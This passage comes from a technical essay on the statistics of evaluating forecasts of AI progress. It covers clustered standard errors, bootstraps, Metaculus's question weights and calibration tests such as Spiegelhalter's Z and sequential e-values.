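For the twelve questions this comes to 0.0255. (The first formula gives 0.0259 because it divides by n − 1 rather than n in one place.) The totals S_c are sums of deviations from the record's own average, so they add up to zero. If all the questions form a single cluster, its total is zero and so is the standard error, however uncertain the result. With a few clusters, the estimate is too small on average. When G clusters are independent and equally large, the estimated variance averages (G − 1)/G of the true variance, so with four clusters it is a quarter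 too low on average. It also varies a lot between records because it is calculated from only G totals.

Econometricians routinely correct both faults. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, describe the most widely used correction, which for a simple average multiplies the variance by G/(G − 1). In the example, this raises the standard error from 0.0255 to 0.0294. The analyst then takes critical values from a t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom, whose heavier tails allow for error in the estimated standard error. With 3 degrees of freedom, a 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors on either side of the average instead of 1.96. The interval for the twelve questions is then −0.05 to 0.13, compared with a naive interval of 0.004 to 0.076.

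If the clusters are the same size and their averages follow a normal distribution, these two steps together are exactly right. A short calculation shows what happens to an analyst who skips them and calls any difference above 1.96 uncorrected standard errors significant:

| Clusters | False positives (5% intended) | Critical value after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 12.7 |
| 4 | 19% | 3.18 |
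| 8 | 11% | 2.36 |
| 20 | 7% | 2.09 |
| 40 | 6% | 2.02 |

Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2008) report in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors* that standard tests can find too many effects when there are five to thirty clusters. MacKinnon and colleagues reject any fixed threshold. They write that the usual method is fairly reliable with 20 clusters in very favourable cases but can fail with 200 or more in unfavourable ones.

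A case is unfavourable mostly when its clusters differ from one another, above all in size. In a simulation that MacKinnon and colleagues cite, one cluster held half of the observations. Adding more small clusters made the test worse, and with 201 clusters it found a false effect nearly half the time. The same imbalance arises in research on corporate law, which often clusters by state, because about half of all US companies are incorporated in Delaware. It could easily arise in an AI record too, if one model release settled half of the questions. Very small clusters do little harm but also add little, so a record with five large clusters and fifteen single questions has, for this purpose, about five clusters rather than twenty.

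Two further corrections adjust each cluster's deviations for that cluster's influence on the average. For a plain average over equal clusters, they give the same 0.0294 as the simple correction. When clusters differ in size, the one that MacKinnon and colleagues call CV₃ performs better in simulations, though it can still produce too many false positives. It is a jackknife, in which the analyst leaves out one cluster at a time and measures how much the result changes. The recalculated averages are also worth publishing, because they let readers judge without any theory how much of the result depends on a single subject. In the example, the average of 0.04 falls to 0.02 without the mathematics questions and rises to 0.067 without the cybersecurity questions.

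Clustered standard errors are even less reliable for comparisons between two periods. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether forecasters did worse after ChatGPT's release than before, and treats all the later questions as one cluster. The later scores' deviations from their own average add up to zero, so that cluster contributes nothing to the standard error of the comparison. Economists have the same problem when they study a policy that affects only one state. MacKinnon and colleagues report that the standard error can then easily be too small by a factor of five or more, and that adding clusters to the other side of the comparison does not help.

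### Resampling questions and resampling clusters

A bootstrap replaces the formula with repeated simulation. The ordinary version treats each question as a separate piece of evidence:

1. Draw n questions at random from the record, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Calculate the average score difference for this artificial record.
3. Repeat several thousand times.
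4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

Resampling the twelve questions individually gives an interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.07, which is about the same as the naive standard error gives and too narrow for the same reason. The first forecaster did better only on cybersecurity, so the interval should allow for a record without any such subject. But when questions are resampled individually, only 3% of the artificial records contain no cybersecurity questions.

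The cluster bootstrap changes the first step by drawing G whole clusters with replacement, keeping all the questions in each one together. With four subjects as the clusters, a draw leaves out cybersecurity 32% of the time. There are only 256 equally likely draws, so the analyst can list them all. The middle 95% of their averages runs from −0.015 to 0.085, which includes zero.

| Method, for the same twelve differences | 95% interval |
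|---|---|
| Naive standard error, 11 degrees of freedom | 0.004 to 0.076 |
| Ordinary bootstrap | about 0.01 to 0.07 |
| Cluster bootstrap | −0.015 to 0.085 |
| Corrected clustered standard error, 3 degrees of freedom | −0.054 to 0.134 |

The cluster bootstrap interval is still much too narrow here, because its standard error is the uncorrected 0.0255 and its percentiles don't account for there being only four clusters. When clusters differ in size, the artificial records also vary in size. In a record of 64 questions with one cluster of 36 and seven of 4, a draw of eight clusters can contain from 32 to 288 questions, and it leaves out the large cluster 34% of the time.

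Cameron and colleagues studied a refinement called the bootstrap-t. For each artificial record, the analyst subtracts the original average from the record's average and divides the difference by the record's clustered standard error. The analyst then takes critical values from the distribution of these ratios instead of using 1.96. This accounts for the unreliability of the standard error, at least when there are enough clusters to resample. With four clusters, 4 of the 256 possible draws consist of one cluster repeated four times, so their standard error is zero and the ratio is undefined.

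Studies of forecasting use both kinds of resampling. Li, Li and Cong (2026, *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*) scored AI models on 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions about general topics and resampled single markets 10,000 times. The newer of two Claude Opus versions had a Brier score only 0.009 worse than the older one, but the interval for the difference excluded zero. They sampled the questions from more than 600,000 markets, so few may concern the same event, but the interval does not account for those that do. Because the difference is so small, a modest correlation between questions might be enough to make it statistically insignificant.

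*Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers* (Żatuchin, 2026) tested forecasts of whether Google's Gemini model would name particular brands when a buyer asked for software recommendations. Each round of testing produced 648 outcomes, but they came from only nine families of questions, repeated in three languages and for two countries. Żatuchin resampled whole families, which kept related questions together. A forecast from each question's own history beat one from each brand's overall history by 0.053 on the Brier score, with an interval from 0.025 to 0.086. Żatuchin calls the paper's intervals approximate because there are only nine clusters.

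### The wild cluster bootstrap

The wild cluster bootstrap keeps every cluster in every artificial record and changes the signs of the scores instead. Suppose the two forecasters are equally good. A subject on which the second won by 0.10 could then just as well have gone to the first by 0.10, so each cluster's result has an arbitrary sign. The test builds on this idea:

1. Calculate the average score difference divided by its clustered standard error.
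2. Toss a coin for each cluster, and on tails reverse the sign of every difference in it.
3. Recalculate the ratio.
4. Repeat, and find the share of ratios at least as far from zero as the original.

That share is the p-value, the probability of a result at least this large if the two forecasters were equally good. In regression models, the same procedure reverses the signs of residuals from a model fitted with the hypothesis under test imposed. MacKinnon and colleagues recommend running at least one variant of this restricted version almost every time data are clustered, because it is often much more reliable than the standard tests.

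With four clusters there are only 16 patterns of signs. Six of them give a ratio at least as far from zero as the real one, so the p-value is 0.375. Even if all four subjects had favoured the second forecaster, the p-value could not have fallen below 2/16, or 0.125, because reversing none or all of the signs always gives a ratio at least as far from zero as the real one. The test therefore needs at least six clusters to reach the conventional 5% level. With six, the lowest possible p-value is 2/64, or 0.031. In one round of Żatuchin's study, the forecast beat three simpler ones in all nine families, and the paper reports that an exact test of this kind gave a p-value of 0.0039, or 2/512, the lowest possible with nine clusters.

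Reversing signs makes sense only if wins and losses are about equally large, which is often untrue for forecasts of rare breakthroughs. Suppose six possible breakthroughs are independent and each has a 12.5% chance of happening. One forecaster says 5% every time and another says 20%. Their expected Brier scores are equal, but the first forecaster wins by 0.0375 when a breakthrough doesn't happen and loses by 0.2625 when it does. There is a 45% chance that none of the six happens. The first forecaster then wins every time by the same margin, so the clustered standard error is zero. Resampling cannot produce a breakthrough that isn't in the data, so every cluster bootstrap gives an interval of zero width. The sign-reversal test gives a p-value of 0.031. At the 5% level, that test therefore wrongly finds a difference between the forecasters at least 45% of the time.

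### Which questions belong together

Analysts could group AI questions by benchmark, topic, date or cause. Grouping by benchmark is easy and objective, but OpenAI's o3 announcement raised the top scores on both FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified, so clusters defined by benchmark were not independent. Grouping by topic would put two mathematics benchmarks together but still separate mathematics from coding. Grouping by date accounts for a release that affects many subjects, but it separates two questions about the same benchmark in successive years, even though a forecaster who misunderstands that benchmark will make the same mistake on both.

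Grouping questions by cause is right in principle, because dependence between forecast errors comes from shared causes. But nobody knows which release will settle which questions until they resolve. An analyst can avoid choosing the groups after the fact by writing them down, with reasons, when the questions open, and can also publish results for a coarser grouping.

The choice of clusters can greatly change a result. In the twelve-question example, suppose the three questions on each subject resolved in March, August and December, in the order listed. If we cluster by month, the deviations from the average sum to 0.01, 0 and −0.01, and the corrected standard error is 0.0014. The average of 0.04 is now 28 standard errors above zero, compared with the 4.3 required with 2 degrees of freedom. Each month contains one question from every subject, so large and small differences cancel within it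 and the monthly totals are almost identical. Comparing months therefore misses the variation between subjects, which is the main source of uncertainty.

MacKinnon and colleagues discuss two rules of thumb. One is to use the coarsest feasible grouping, which is dangerous when it leaves few clusters. The other, more cautious rule is to use the grouping that gives the largest standard error, which in the example is subject rather than month. Clustering too finely usually produces too many false positives, while clustering too coarsely reduces the test's power and, when there are few clusters, can also produce false positives. Formal tests can compare a fine grouping with a coarse one, but an analyst who relies on such a test to choose will sometimes pick the fine grouping by mistake and report too small a standard error.

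Questions can also be related by both subject and date. Two-way clustering adds the variance from clustering by subject to the variance from clustering by date, then subtracts the variance from clustering questions that share both, which would otherwise be counted twice. Before any small-sample correction, this gives a standard error of 0.020 for the twelve questions, less than the 0.0255 from clustering by subject alone. With so few clusters, the subtraction is unreliable and can make the variance negative. Omitting the subtraction, which MacKinnon and colleagues say has some theoretical support, gives 0.0255 again.

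None of these groupings accounts for a shock that affects the whole record. Suppose an unexpectedly fast year adds 0.06 to all twelve differences, because the second forecaster expected faster progress on every question. The average rises to 0.10, but the deviations from the average don't change, so the corrected standard error stays at 0.0294. The average is now 3.4 standard errors above zero, which passes the 3.18 threshold. The analyst would report a significant difference in skill, even though the extra 0.06 came from one event.

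The calculation is correct, but for a narrower question than the one people usually care about, which is how the same two forecasters would compare in a year without the shock. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger imaginary set. If the clusters are subjects within a single year, that set consists of other subjects in the same year. The standard error then describes only how much the result might have changed if the questions had covered, say, robotics and biology.

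### Metaculus's question weights

Metaculus proposed its weights in 2024 for a tournament in which AI bots, and human forecasters for comparison, answered general questions about subjects such as elections, epidemics and geomagnetic storms. The tournament did not test anyone's forecasts about AI, but its method would apply to them. An independent question has a weight of 1. In a group of N logically related questions, such as whether a quantity will exceed each of several thresholds, every question has the weight

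log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1).

Three related questions have a weight of 0.5 each and 1.5 in total. When a question appears for the k-th time, its weight is 1/k, so the first repeat counts as half a question and the second repeat as a third of one. Twelve monthly questions about which company has the best AI model would count as 3.1 questions. The weight ignores what happened between repeats, although a major release could make the later question almost new. Metaculus used judgement for questions that were similar but neither repeated nor logically related, such as those on the popularity of Donald Trump and of Kamala Harris on two dates a month apart. About 40% of the questions had a weight of 1, and the rest had weights between 0.4 and 0.6.

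The total weight of a group plays the part of an effective sample size, so each group size implies a value of ρ. Setting the total equal to N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ] and solving gives

ρ = [(N + 1)/log₂(N + 1) − 1]/(N − 1).

| Questions in the group | Weight of each | Total weight | Implied ρ | Effective sample size of evenly spaced thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 1.06 | 0.89 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
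| 6 | 0.40 | 2.41 | 0.30 | 1.71 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 3.75 | 0.21 | 1.88 |
| 64 | 0.09 | 5.93 | 0.16 | 1.97 |

The formula thus assumes that two related questions are nearly identical and that 64 are only weakly correlated. That might suit a group that becomes more varied as it grows, such as a list of countries, but it does not suit thresholds. The last column assumes N thresholds that divide the possible results into N + 1 equally likely ranges. The number of thresholds passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to N, with variance N(N + 2)/12. Independent outcomes with the same probabilities would have a total variance of N(N + 2)/[6(N + 1)]. Dividing the first variance by the second gives a design effect of (N + 1)/2, so the effective sample size is 2N/(N + 1), which is always below 2. This applies to a test of bias, and to a comparison between two forecasters who differ by the same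 margin on every threshold.

The formula is exactly right for three thresholds. For six, the size of the largest group in the tournament, it gives 2.4, while the calculation gives 1.7. Metaculus's example of a group of 64 is the teams in a basketball championship, only one of which can win. Because the formula depends only on group size, it would give these teams the same weights as 64 thresholds on one benchmark, even though the teams' outcomes are negatively correlated.

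Metaculus uses a weighted t-test to check whether a bot differs from the human forecasters. The standard error is the weighted standard deviation of the score differences divided by the square root of the total weight, and the degrees of freedom are the total weight minus one. In the twelve-question example, each subject is a group of three, so the total weight is 6. The standard error is 0.022 or 0.024, depending on the divisor in the standard deviation. The average difference is therefore 1.6 to 1.8 standard errors above zero, short of the 2.57 required with 5 degrees of freedom. The corrected clustered standard error is larger, at 0.029, because the weights correspond to a correlation of 0.5 within each subject and the correlation in these data is about 0.84.

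The weighted bootstrap draws questions with probabilities proportional to their weights, and the number of draws equals the total weight. It still draws questions individually rather than in whole groups. The extra uncertainty comes entirely from the smaller number of draws, so if the weights are too high, the bootstrap makes the same error as the t-test and cannot serve as a check on it.

Unlike clustered standard errors, question weights do not require a large number of clusters, because they do not depend on a correlation estimated from the results. This is an advantage for short records. The weights can also be fixed before any outcome is known, and Metaculus planned to fix them at the launch of each question in its next tournament.

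### The interim results

In September 2024, Metaculus published provisional results from a tournament of more than 300 questions, many of them still open. Ten paid professional forecasters were answering 100 of the questions. A bot that had answered every question resolved by then had a total weight of 47 in its comparison with the professionals. The comparison used a score based on the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome, and positive scores favoured the bot.

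The top-ranked bot, mf-bot-3, had an average score with a 95% interval from −14 to 28 by the weighted t-test and from −8 to 20 by the weighted bootstrap. Both intervals include zero, so the bot could have been better or worse than the professionals. By the t-test, no bot was significantly better than the professionals and eight were significantly worse; by the bootstrap, nine were significantly worse. Metaculus had expected the bootstrap to be the more cautious method, and adopted the t-test after finding that the bootstrap was less cautious.

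The gap between the two intervals is hard to explain. As described, both methods use the same weighted spread and the same total weight, so their standard errors should be nearly equal. With a total weight of 30 or more, the t distribution widens an interval by only about 4%, but the published t-test interval is almost 50% wider than the bootstrap interval. A few extreme scores may account for part of this. For a bot with a total weight of only 5, the t-test interval was −115 to 130 and the bootstrap interval was −4 to 10. The bootstrap is useless at that size because, if the five or so scores happen to be similar, resampling them can only produce similar scores.

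Weighting also changed the bots' rankings. mf-bot-1 rose from 13th to 6th, partly because three bad forecasts about geomagnetic storms now counted as one and a half. RyansAGI fell from 18th to 36th, although it had answered more than 100 questions. Metaculus concludes that rankings are very noisy even with that many questions, and expects weights to reduce the noise. The changes in rank are better evidence that rankings are noisy than that weights reduce the noise. RyansAGI's fall shows that the weights matter, but not that its new rank is closer to its true skill.

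Single questions also affected the rankings. The bot mf-bot-3 did best in the comparison with professionals but ranked only 40th among bots. It lost 383 points on one question, where it gave a 1% chance to a song winning an award and the song won. The professionals had not answered that question, so it did not affect the comparison with them. Over 100 equally weighted questions, that loss would lower the average score by almost 4 points.

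Metaculus acknowledges that its method "does not capture the full covariance between questions." The weights discount questions within a group but treat separate groups as independent, which leaves out the correlation that matters most for an AI record. If each benchmark is its own group, eight benchmarks with eight thresholds each would have a total weight of 22.5, whether eight separate developments settled them or a single release settled all 64 questions. Putting all 64 in one group would reduce the total to 5.9, and the method has no rule for choosing between these groupings.

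## Testing whether a forecaster is calibrated

To test calibration, an analyst works out how much a calibrated forecaster's record could vary by chance, then checks whether the real record falls outside that range. A forecast of 30% implies that the outcome has a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the analyst doesn't have to estimate the variance from a short record. But giving 30% to each of twenty questions doesn't determine how often they will resolve the same way, so the analyst must also specify how the outcomes are related. The standard tests treat them as independent.

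### The reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots how often events happened against the probabilities the forecaster gave them. The analyst sorts the forecasts into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and draws one point for each bin, with the average forecast on the horizontal axis and the share of events that happened on the vertical axis. A calibrated forecaster's points lie near the diagonal. Points above the diagonal mean events happened more often than the forecaster expected, and points that rise less steeply than the diagonal mean the forecasts were too extreme.

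Sixty-four AI questions split into ten bins leave about six per bin. If six independent questions each have a 30% chance of a Yes, a 95% range for the number of Yeses runs from none to four, so a point on the calibration curve anywhere from 0% to 67% is compatible with calibration. Narrowing that range to about 10 percentage points on either side of 30% takes 84 questions in that bin, and the same precision in all ten bins takes about 670. If outcomes have a correlation of 0.2, no number of questions is enough, because the standard deviation of the share of Yeses stays above √(0.2 × 0.21), or about 20 percentage points. A shared shock also tends to move the points in all the bins in the same direction, so a single year of fast AI progress can put the whole curve above the diagonal.

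The choice of bins also affects how calibrated a forecaster looks. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, plotted 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equal bins and got three drastically different diagrams. They instead used an algorithm that sorts the forecasts and merges neighbours whenever the higher forecast has a lower frequency of rain, until the frequencies never decrease. For one weather model at Niamey, it merged all forecasts between 17% and 38% into a single bin, in which rain fell 12.5% of the time. This method removes an arbitrary choice, but it adds no information about how the outcomes depend on one another.

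### Simulating a calibrated forecaster

Bröcker and Smith (2007), in *Increasing the reliability of reliability diagrams*, added consistency bars to the diagram, which mark how far each point could stray from the diagonal if the forecasts were calibrated. They obtained the bars by resampling. In its simplest form, outcome resampling has four steps:

1. For each question, draw a Yes with a probability equal to the forecast, and otherwise a No.
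2. Calculate the share of Yeses in each bin, or the average Brier score, for these artificial outcomes.
3. Repeat several thousand times.
4. See where the real result falls among the simulated ones.

Outcome resampling keeps the questions and forecasts fixed and replaces the real outcomes with randomly drawn ones. It works for small samples and for any statistic, and Metaculus used it on its 64 AI questions. It assumes that outcomes are independent, because its first step draws each one separately. The cluster bootstrap instead resamples the real outcomes to see how much a result varies.

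Dimitriadis and colleagues extended the method to their own diagrams. Their consistency bands surround the diagonal and show where a calibrated forecaster's curve could fall, while their confidence bands surround the observed curve and show where the true frequencies could lie. They warn that both assume the forecasts are independent, or at least exchangeable, meaning that the order of the questions makes no difference to the probabilities. Exchangeability is not enough for consistency bands. If one model release will settle twenty equally likely questions, the questions are exchangeable, but all twenty will resolve the same way, which separate draws would almost never produce.

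### Spiegelhalter's Z

A single statistic can summarise the whole record. A calibrated forecaster's expected Brier score on a question is p(1 − p), and the actual score differs from it by (1 − 2p)(Y − p), where Y is 1 for Yes and 0 for No. Spiegelhalter's test, which dates from 1986, adds up these differences and divides by the standard deviation that the sum would have under calibration:

Z = Σ(1 − 2pᵢ)(Yᵢ − pᵢ) / √[Σ(1 − 2pᵢ)² pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)].

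With many questions, Z approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so a value beyond ±1.96 rejects calibration at the 5% level. The test relies on independence in its denominator, which sums the variances and omits the covariances.

Z can miss a consistent bias. Consider a forecaster who gives 30% to ten questions, of which five resolve Yes, and 70% to ten others, of which nine resolve Yes. The forecasts are 20 points too low in both groups, but 1 − 2p is +0.4 in the first group and −0.4 in the second, so the errors cancel and Z is zero. Replacing 1 − 2p with 1 turns the formula into a test of bias, which gives 1.95 for the same record.

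A regression proposed by the statistician David Cox in 1958 separates bias from overconfidence. It fits

logit(chance of Yes) = β₁ + β₂ × logit(forecast),

where the logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. Calibration means β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 1. If β₂ is 1, a positive β₁ means that the forecasts were too low. A β₂ between 0 and 1 means that they were too extreme. The usual standard errors for the two coefficients again treat the outcomes as independent.

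### Twenty questions at 30%

Suppose a forecaster gives 30% to each of twenty AI questions, and eleven resolve Yes instead of the expected six. If the outcomes are independent, the number of Yeses has a standard deviation of √(20 × 0.21) = 2.05, so z = 5/2.05 = 2.44. The normal approximation then gives a one-sided probability of 0.7%. The exact binomial chance of eleven or more is 1.7%, so the approximation exaggerates the evidence even when its assumptions hold. Outcome resampling would also give 1.7%, apart from simulation noise. An analyst would normally reject the hypothesis that the forecaster is calibrated.

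With an outcome correlation ρ between every pair, the variance is 1 + 19ρ times as large. For ρ = 0.2 the standard deviation rises to 4.49 and Z falls to 1.11. The beta-binomial model gives an exact tail once the analyst chooses its two parameters to match the forecast and the correlation:

α = p(1 − ρ)/ρ = 1.2 and β = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ = 2.8.

The chance of k Yeses is then C(20, k) × B(k + α, 20 − k + β)/B(α, β), where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions from twenty and B is the beta function. Summing this from k = 11 to k = 20 gives 17.7%.

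| Outcome correlation ρ | Standard deviation of the number of Yeses | Chance of 11 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.05 | 1.7% |
| 0.05 | 2.86 | 6.9% |
| 0.1 | 3.49 | 11.4% |
| 0.2 | 4.49 | 17.7% |

A correlation of 0.05 is already enough to move the result past the conventional 5% threshold.

### Outcome resampling with a common factor

The beta-binomial model requires the same forecast on every question. For a real record with varied forecasts, the analyst can change the first step of outcome resampling. In each round, every question gets a hidden score

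Xᵢ = √r × M + √(1 − r) × εᵢ,

where M is one draw from a standard normal distribution, shared by all the questions, and εᵢ is a separate draw for each question. Question i resolves Yes if Xᵢ exceeds the level that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability pᵢ, which is 0.52 for a 30% forecast. Each question still resolves Yes with exactly the probability that the forecaster gave, so the simulated forecaster is calibrated. But a high M, which stands for a fast year, pushes many questions towards Yes at once. For questions where Yes means slower progress, the analyst reverses the sign of M.

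The hidden correlation r is larger than the outcome correlation it produces. With forecasts of 30%, an r of about 0.33 gives ρ = 0.2. The chance of eleven or more Yeses among the twenty questions is then about 17.5%, almost the same as in the beta-binomial model. If the questions fall into clusters, the analyst can add a second shared draw for each cluster and reduce the weight on εᵢ accordingly.

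The chance of a result this extreme depends on the distribution of the shock as well as the correlation. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a breakthrough that raises every question's chance of a Yes to 91%, and otherwise each chance is 23%. The average is still 30% and the correlation is still 0.2, but the chance of eleven or more Yeses falls to 10%, nearly all of it from the breakthrough. The original result isn't significant under any of these models, but their probabilities differ by almost a factor of two, which an analyst hides by publishing only one.

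### Forecasts of numbers and dates

For a forecast of a number or date, the analyst finds the probability that the forecaster gave to values at or below the true one, called the probability integral transform (PIT). If a forecaster put 90% of the probability below the benchmark score that models eventually reached, the PIT is 0.9. For a calibrated forecaster, PIT values are uniform between 0 and 1, so a tenth of them fall in each tenth of the range. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) explains that a histogram of PIT values that leans to one side indicates bias, and a U shape indicates that the forecast distributions were too narrow.

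The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the share of PIT values below some level and the level itself. With twenty independent questions, a calibrated forecaster produces a gap above 0.29 about 5% of the time. This threshold can be badly wrong when the questions are dependent. For example, if one shock puts all twenty outcomes at the same point of their forecast distributions, the gap is at least 0.5, and the test rejects a calibrated forecaster every time.

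Pinson, McSharry and Madsen (2010), in *Reliability diagrams for non-parametric density forecasts of continuous variables*, criticise consistency bars that assume independence, because calibration requires PIT values to be uniform but not independent. Their example uses almost 1,000 hours of wind speeds at the Horns Rev wind farm off Denmark. The forecast for every hour is the distribution of speeds over the whole period, so it is perfectly calibrated by construction. But one windy hour tends to follow another, so high PIT values come in runs. They therefore simulate series with the same serial correlation, and in their tests the resulting bars covered the true variation significantly better than bars based on independent draws.

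They concede that assuming independence may be acceptable for yes-or-no forecasts, because the forecasts in one probability bin may be few and scattered at random over the period. This reasoning does not apply to AI questions that open together and cover the same months.

The pattern of errors can sometimes rule out a single shared shock as the explanation. *Calibration problem in tails of our election forecast*, a blog post about a model of US presidential elections, checks 150 state results from only three elections. Nearly 10% of them fell outside the model's 95% intervals. Three elections are a small sample, but the misses favoured Democrats in some cases and Republicans in others. A national swing would have pushed the states in one direction, so the author treats the mixture as evidence that the model gave too little probability to extreme results. (One commenter traced a coding error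 that he believed affected the figures, which a member of the modelling team disputed.) Similarly, if a forecaster's narrow intervals for AI progress miss on both sides in the same year, a fast year alone does not explain the misses.

### When each forecast follows the last outcome

Linked events do little harm to a calibration test when the forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) contrasts a weather forecaster who predicts tomorrow's rain each day, having seen whether it rained today, with one who issues all the forecasts for the coming year on 31 December.

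Let eᵢ = Yᵢ − pᵢ be the error on question i, and suppose each pᵢ is the correct probability given everything known when the forecaster states it. If question i resolves before the forecaster answers question j, then eᵢ is already known, so the expected value of eⱼ is zero whatever eᵢ was. The product eᵢeⱼ therefore also has an expected value of zero, and the two errors are uncorrelated.

For example, one question might have a 50% chance of resolving Yes, and a second might have a 70% chance if the first resolves Yes and a 30% chance if it resolves No. The outcomes then have a correlation of 0.4. A forecaster who waits for the first result forecasts 70% or 30% on the second question, and the error on that question (outcome minus forecast) averages zero in both cases. A forecaster who answers both questions in advance forecasts 50% for each. These forecasts are also calibrated, but the error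 on the second question averages +0.2 after a first Yes and −0.2 after a first No, so the errors have the same correlation as the outcomes.

Seillier-Moiseiwitsch and Dawid turned this argument into a family of tests in 1993. As *Evaluating probability forecasts* sets out, the statistic

Σξᵢ(Yᵢ − pᵢ) / √[Σξᵢ² pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]

approaches a standard normal distribution as the number of questions grows, under some regularity conditions. The weights ξᵢ can be anything that the analyst could have fixed before the outcome of question i. Setting ξᵢ = 1 − 2pᵢ gives Spiegelhalter's Z, and setting ξᵢ = 1 gives the test of bias. The formula with no covariances is therefore right for linked events too, provided that the forecasts are sequential.

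The condition on the weights also limits which questions an analyst may select. Dawid proves that a forecaster whose probabilities are coherent (they obey the laws of probability) must expect to be calibrated in the long run on any subset of days, as long as each day is selected before its outcome is known. An analyst may therefore test forecasts for the days that follow rain, but not for only the days on which it rained, because even a well-calibrated forecaster's probabilities of rain would look too low on those days. Someone who examines only the benchmarks that AI systems solved unexpectedly fast makes the same mistake of selecting questions by their outcomes.

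This argument assumes that forecasters learn each outcome before making the next forecast, but in most AI question sets they don't. In the AI Digest survey, people answered by January 2025 and most of the outcomes depended on events up to December, so nobody could use one benchmark's final result to improve a forecast for another. On a platform that allows revisions, forecasters can learn from a release that settles one question and update their forecasts on the questions still open. But a score averaged over time also includes their earlier forecasts, and when a release settles several questions on the same day, forecasters have no time to update any of them.

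If a platform opened a new batch of questions each month, after the previous batch had resolved, a calibrated forecaster's errors could still be correlated within a month, but their total errors in different months would be uncorrelated. An analyst could then treat each month as a cluster. A year of fast AI progress would not explain twelve months of errors in one direction, because a calibrated forecaster would have adjusted after the first few. This would only test forecasts one month ahead, though, and someone can be calibrated at that range while misjudging the next five years.

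### Tests that run while questions resolve

Analysts of AI forecasts rarely fix the number of questions in advance. They look at the record after a striking release, or wait for more questions when the result is unclear. Both habits make false positives more likely. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated two equally good forecasters over 600 questions. When the analyst checked after 150, 300, 450 and 600 questions and stopped at the first significant result, an ordinary t-test at the 5% level found a false difference 12% of the time.

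E-values allow an analyst to look at any time. An e-value is a non-negative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. The easiest way to understand one is as a bet against the forecaster, starting with one dollar. If the forecaster says p and the bettor believes q, the bet multiplies the money by q/p after a Yes and by (1 − q)/(1 − p) after a No. When p is correct, the expected multiplier is

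p × (q/p) + (1 − p) × (1 − q)/(1 − p) = 1,

so the bettor cannot expect to profit. If each forecast follows the previous outcome, the bettor can stake everything again on each question, and the money after n questions is the product of the n multipliers. The chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. An analyst can reject calibration at the 5% level as soon as the money reaches 20 dollars.

In the example of twenty questions forecast at 30%, a bettor who always believes 50% multiplies the money by 1.67 after each Yes and by 0.71 after each No. Eleven Yeses and nine Noes turn 1 dollar into 13.3, short of the 20 needed to reject calibration. Even the best constant belief in hindsight, 55%, would have produced only 14.7. The binomial test rejects calibration on the same record, so the freedom to look at any time reduces statistical power. Stopping early can recover some of that power if the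 outcomes come in a favorable order. If the last two questions had both resolved No, the bettor would have held 26 dollars after the eighteenth, and the analyst could have stopped there and rejected calibration.

For forecasts of numbers, Arnold and colleagues bet on the next probability integral transform (PIT) value, using a distribution fitted to the earlier ones. In their simulations with 360 forecasts, the method had similar power to established tests as long as the analyst could stop early. By default, it places no bets on the first ten outcomes because it needs some data to fit the distribution. Losing ten outcomes matters little in meteorology, but it would remove half of a twenty-question AI record.

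Multiplying is valid only for sequential forecasts. If one release settles all twenty questions the same way, the bettor has a 30% chance of getting twenty Yeses and ending with 27,000 dollars. The expected value of the product is then about 8,200 instead of 1, and the test wrongly rejects calibration 30% of the time. For questions that are open together, the analyst can average the multipliers instead, because an average of e-values is an e-value under any form of dependence. In the example the average is 1.24, which is almost no evidence against calibration. With forecasts of 30%, the average cannot exceed 1/0.3 = 3.3, whatever the bettor believed. This limit is reasonable because a single event with a 30% chance could have produced all the Yeses.

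Forecasts that overlap in time need both operations. Suppose a forecaster makes a prediction every month about the situation a year later. Henzi and Ziegel, and Arnold and colleagues, divide such forecasts into streams so that, within each stream, every forecast follows the previous outcome. Here there are twelve streams: all the January forecasts, all the February forecasts, and so on. With forecasts h periods ahead, the combined e-value is

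e = (1/h) × Σ(streams) Π(forecasts in the stream) Eᵢ,

so the analyst multiplies within each stream and averages across the h streams. Five years of monthly forecasts give sixty forecasts but only five multipliers per stream. If the forecaster said 30% every time and all sixty resolved Yes, the bettor who believes 50% would have 1.67⁵ = 12.9 dollars, still not enough to reject.

Overlap also limits the analyst's freedom to stop the test. When the analyst looks at the record, several forecasts have not yet resolved. Arnold and colleagues show that the analyst must either include those forecasts once they resolve or demand stronger evidence. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) gives the higher threshold as e × log(h)/α, where e is the constant 2.718. For monthly forecasts one year ahead (h = 12), this raises the threshold at the 5% level (α = 0.05) from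 20 to 135.

### What a result of "not significant" leaves open

A record can pass a calibration test because the forecaster is calibrated or because the test is weak. For the twenty questions forecast at 30%, a one-sided test at the 5% level rejects calibration if ten or more resolve Yes, assuming independent outcomes. If each question really had a 45% chance, the test would have a 41% chance of rejecting calibration, so it would miss the 15-point bias more often than it detected it. With an outcome correlation of 0.2, the threshold has to rise to sixteen Yeses to keep the false-positive rate below 5%, and the chance of detecting the same bias falls to 11%.

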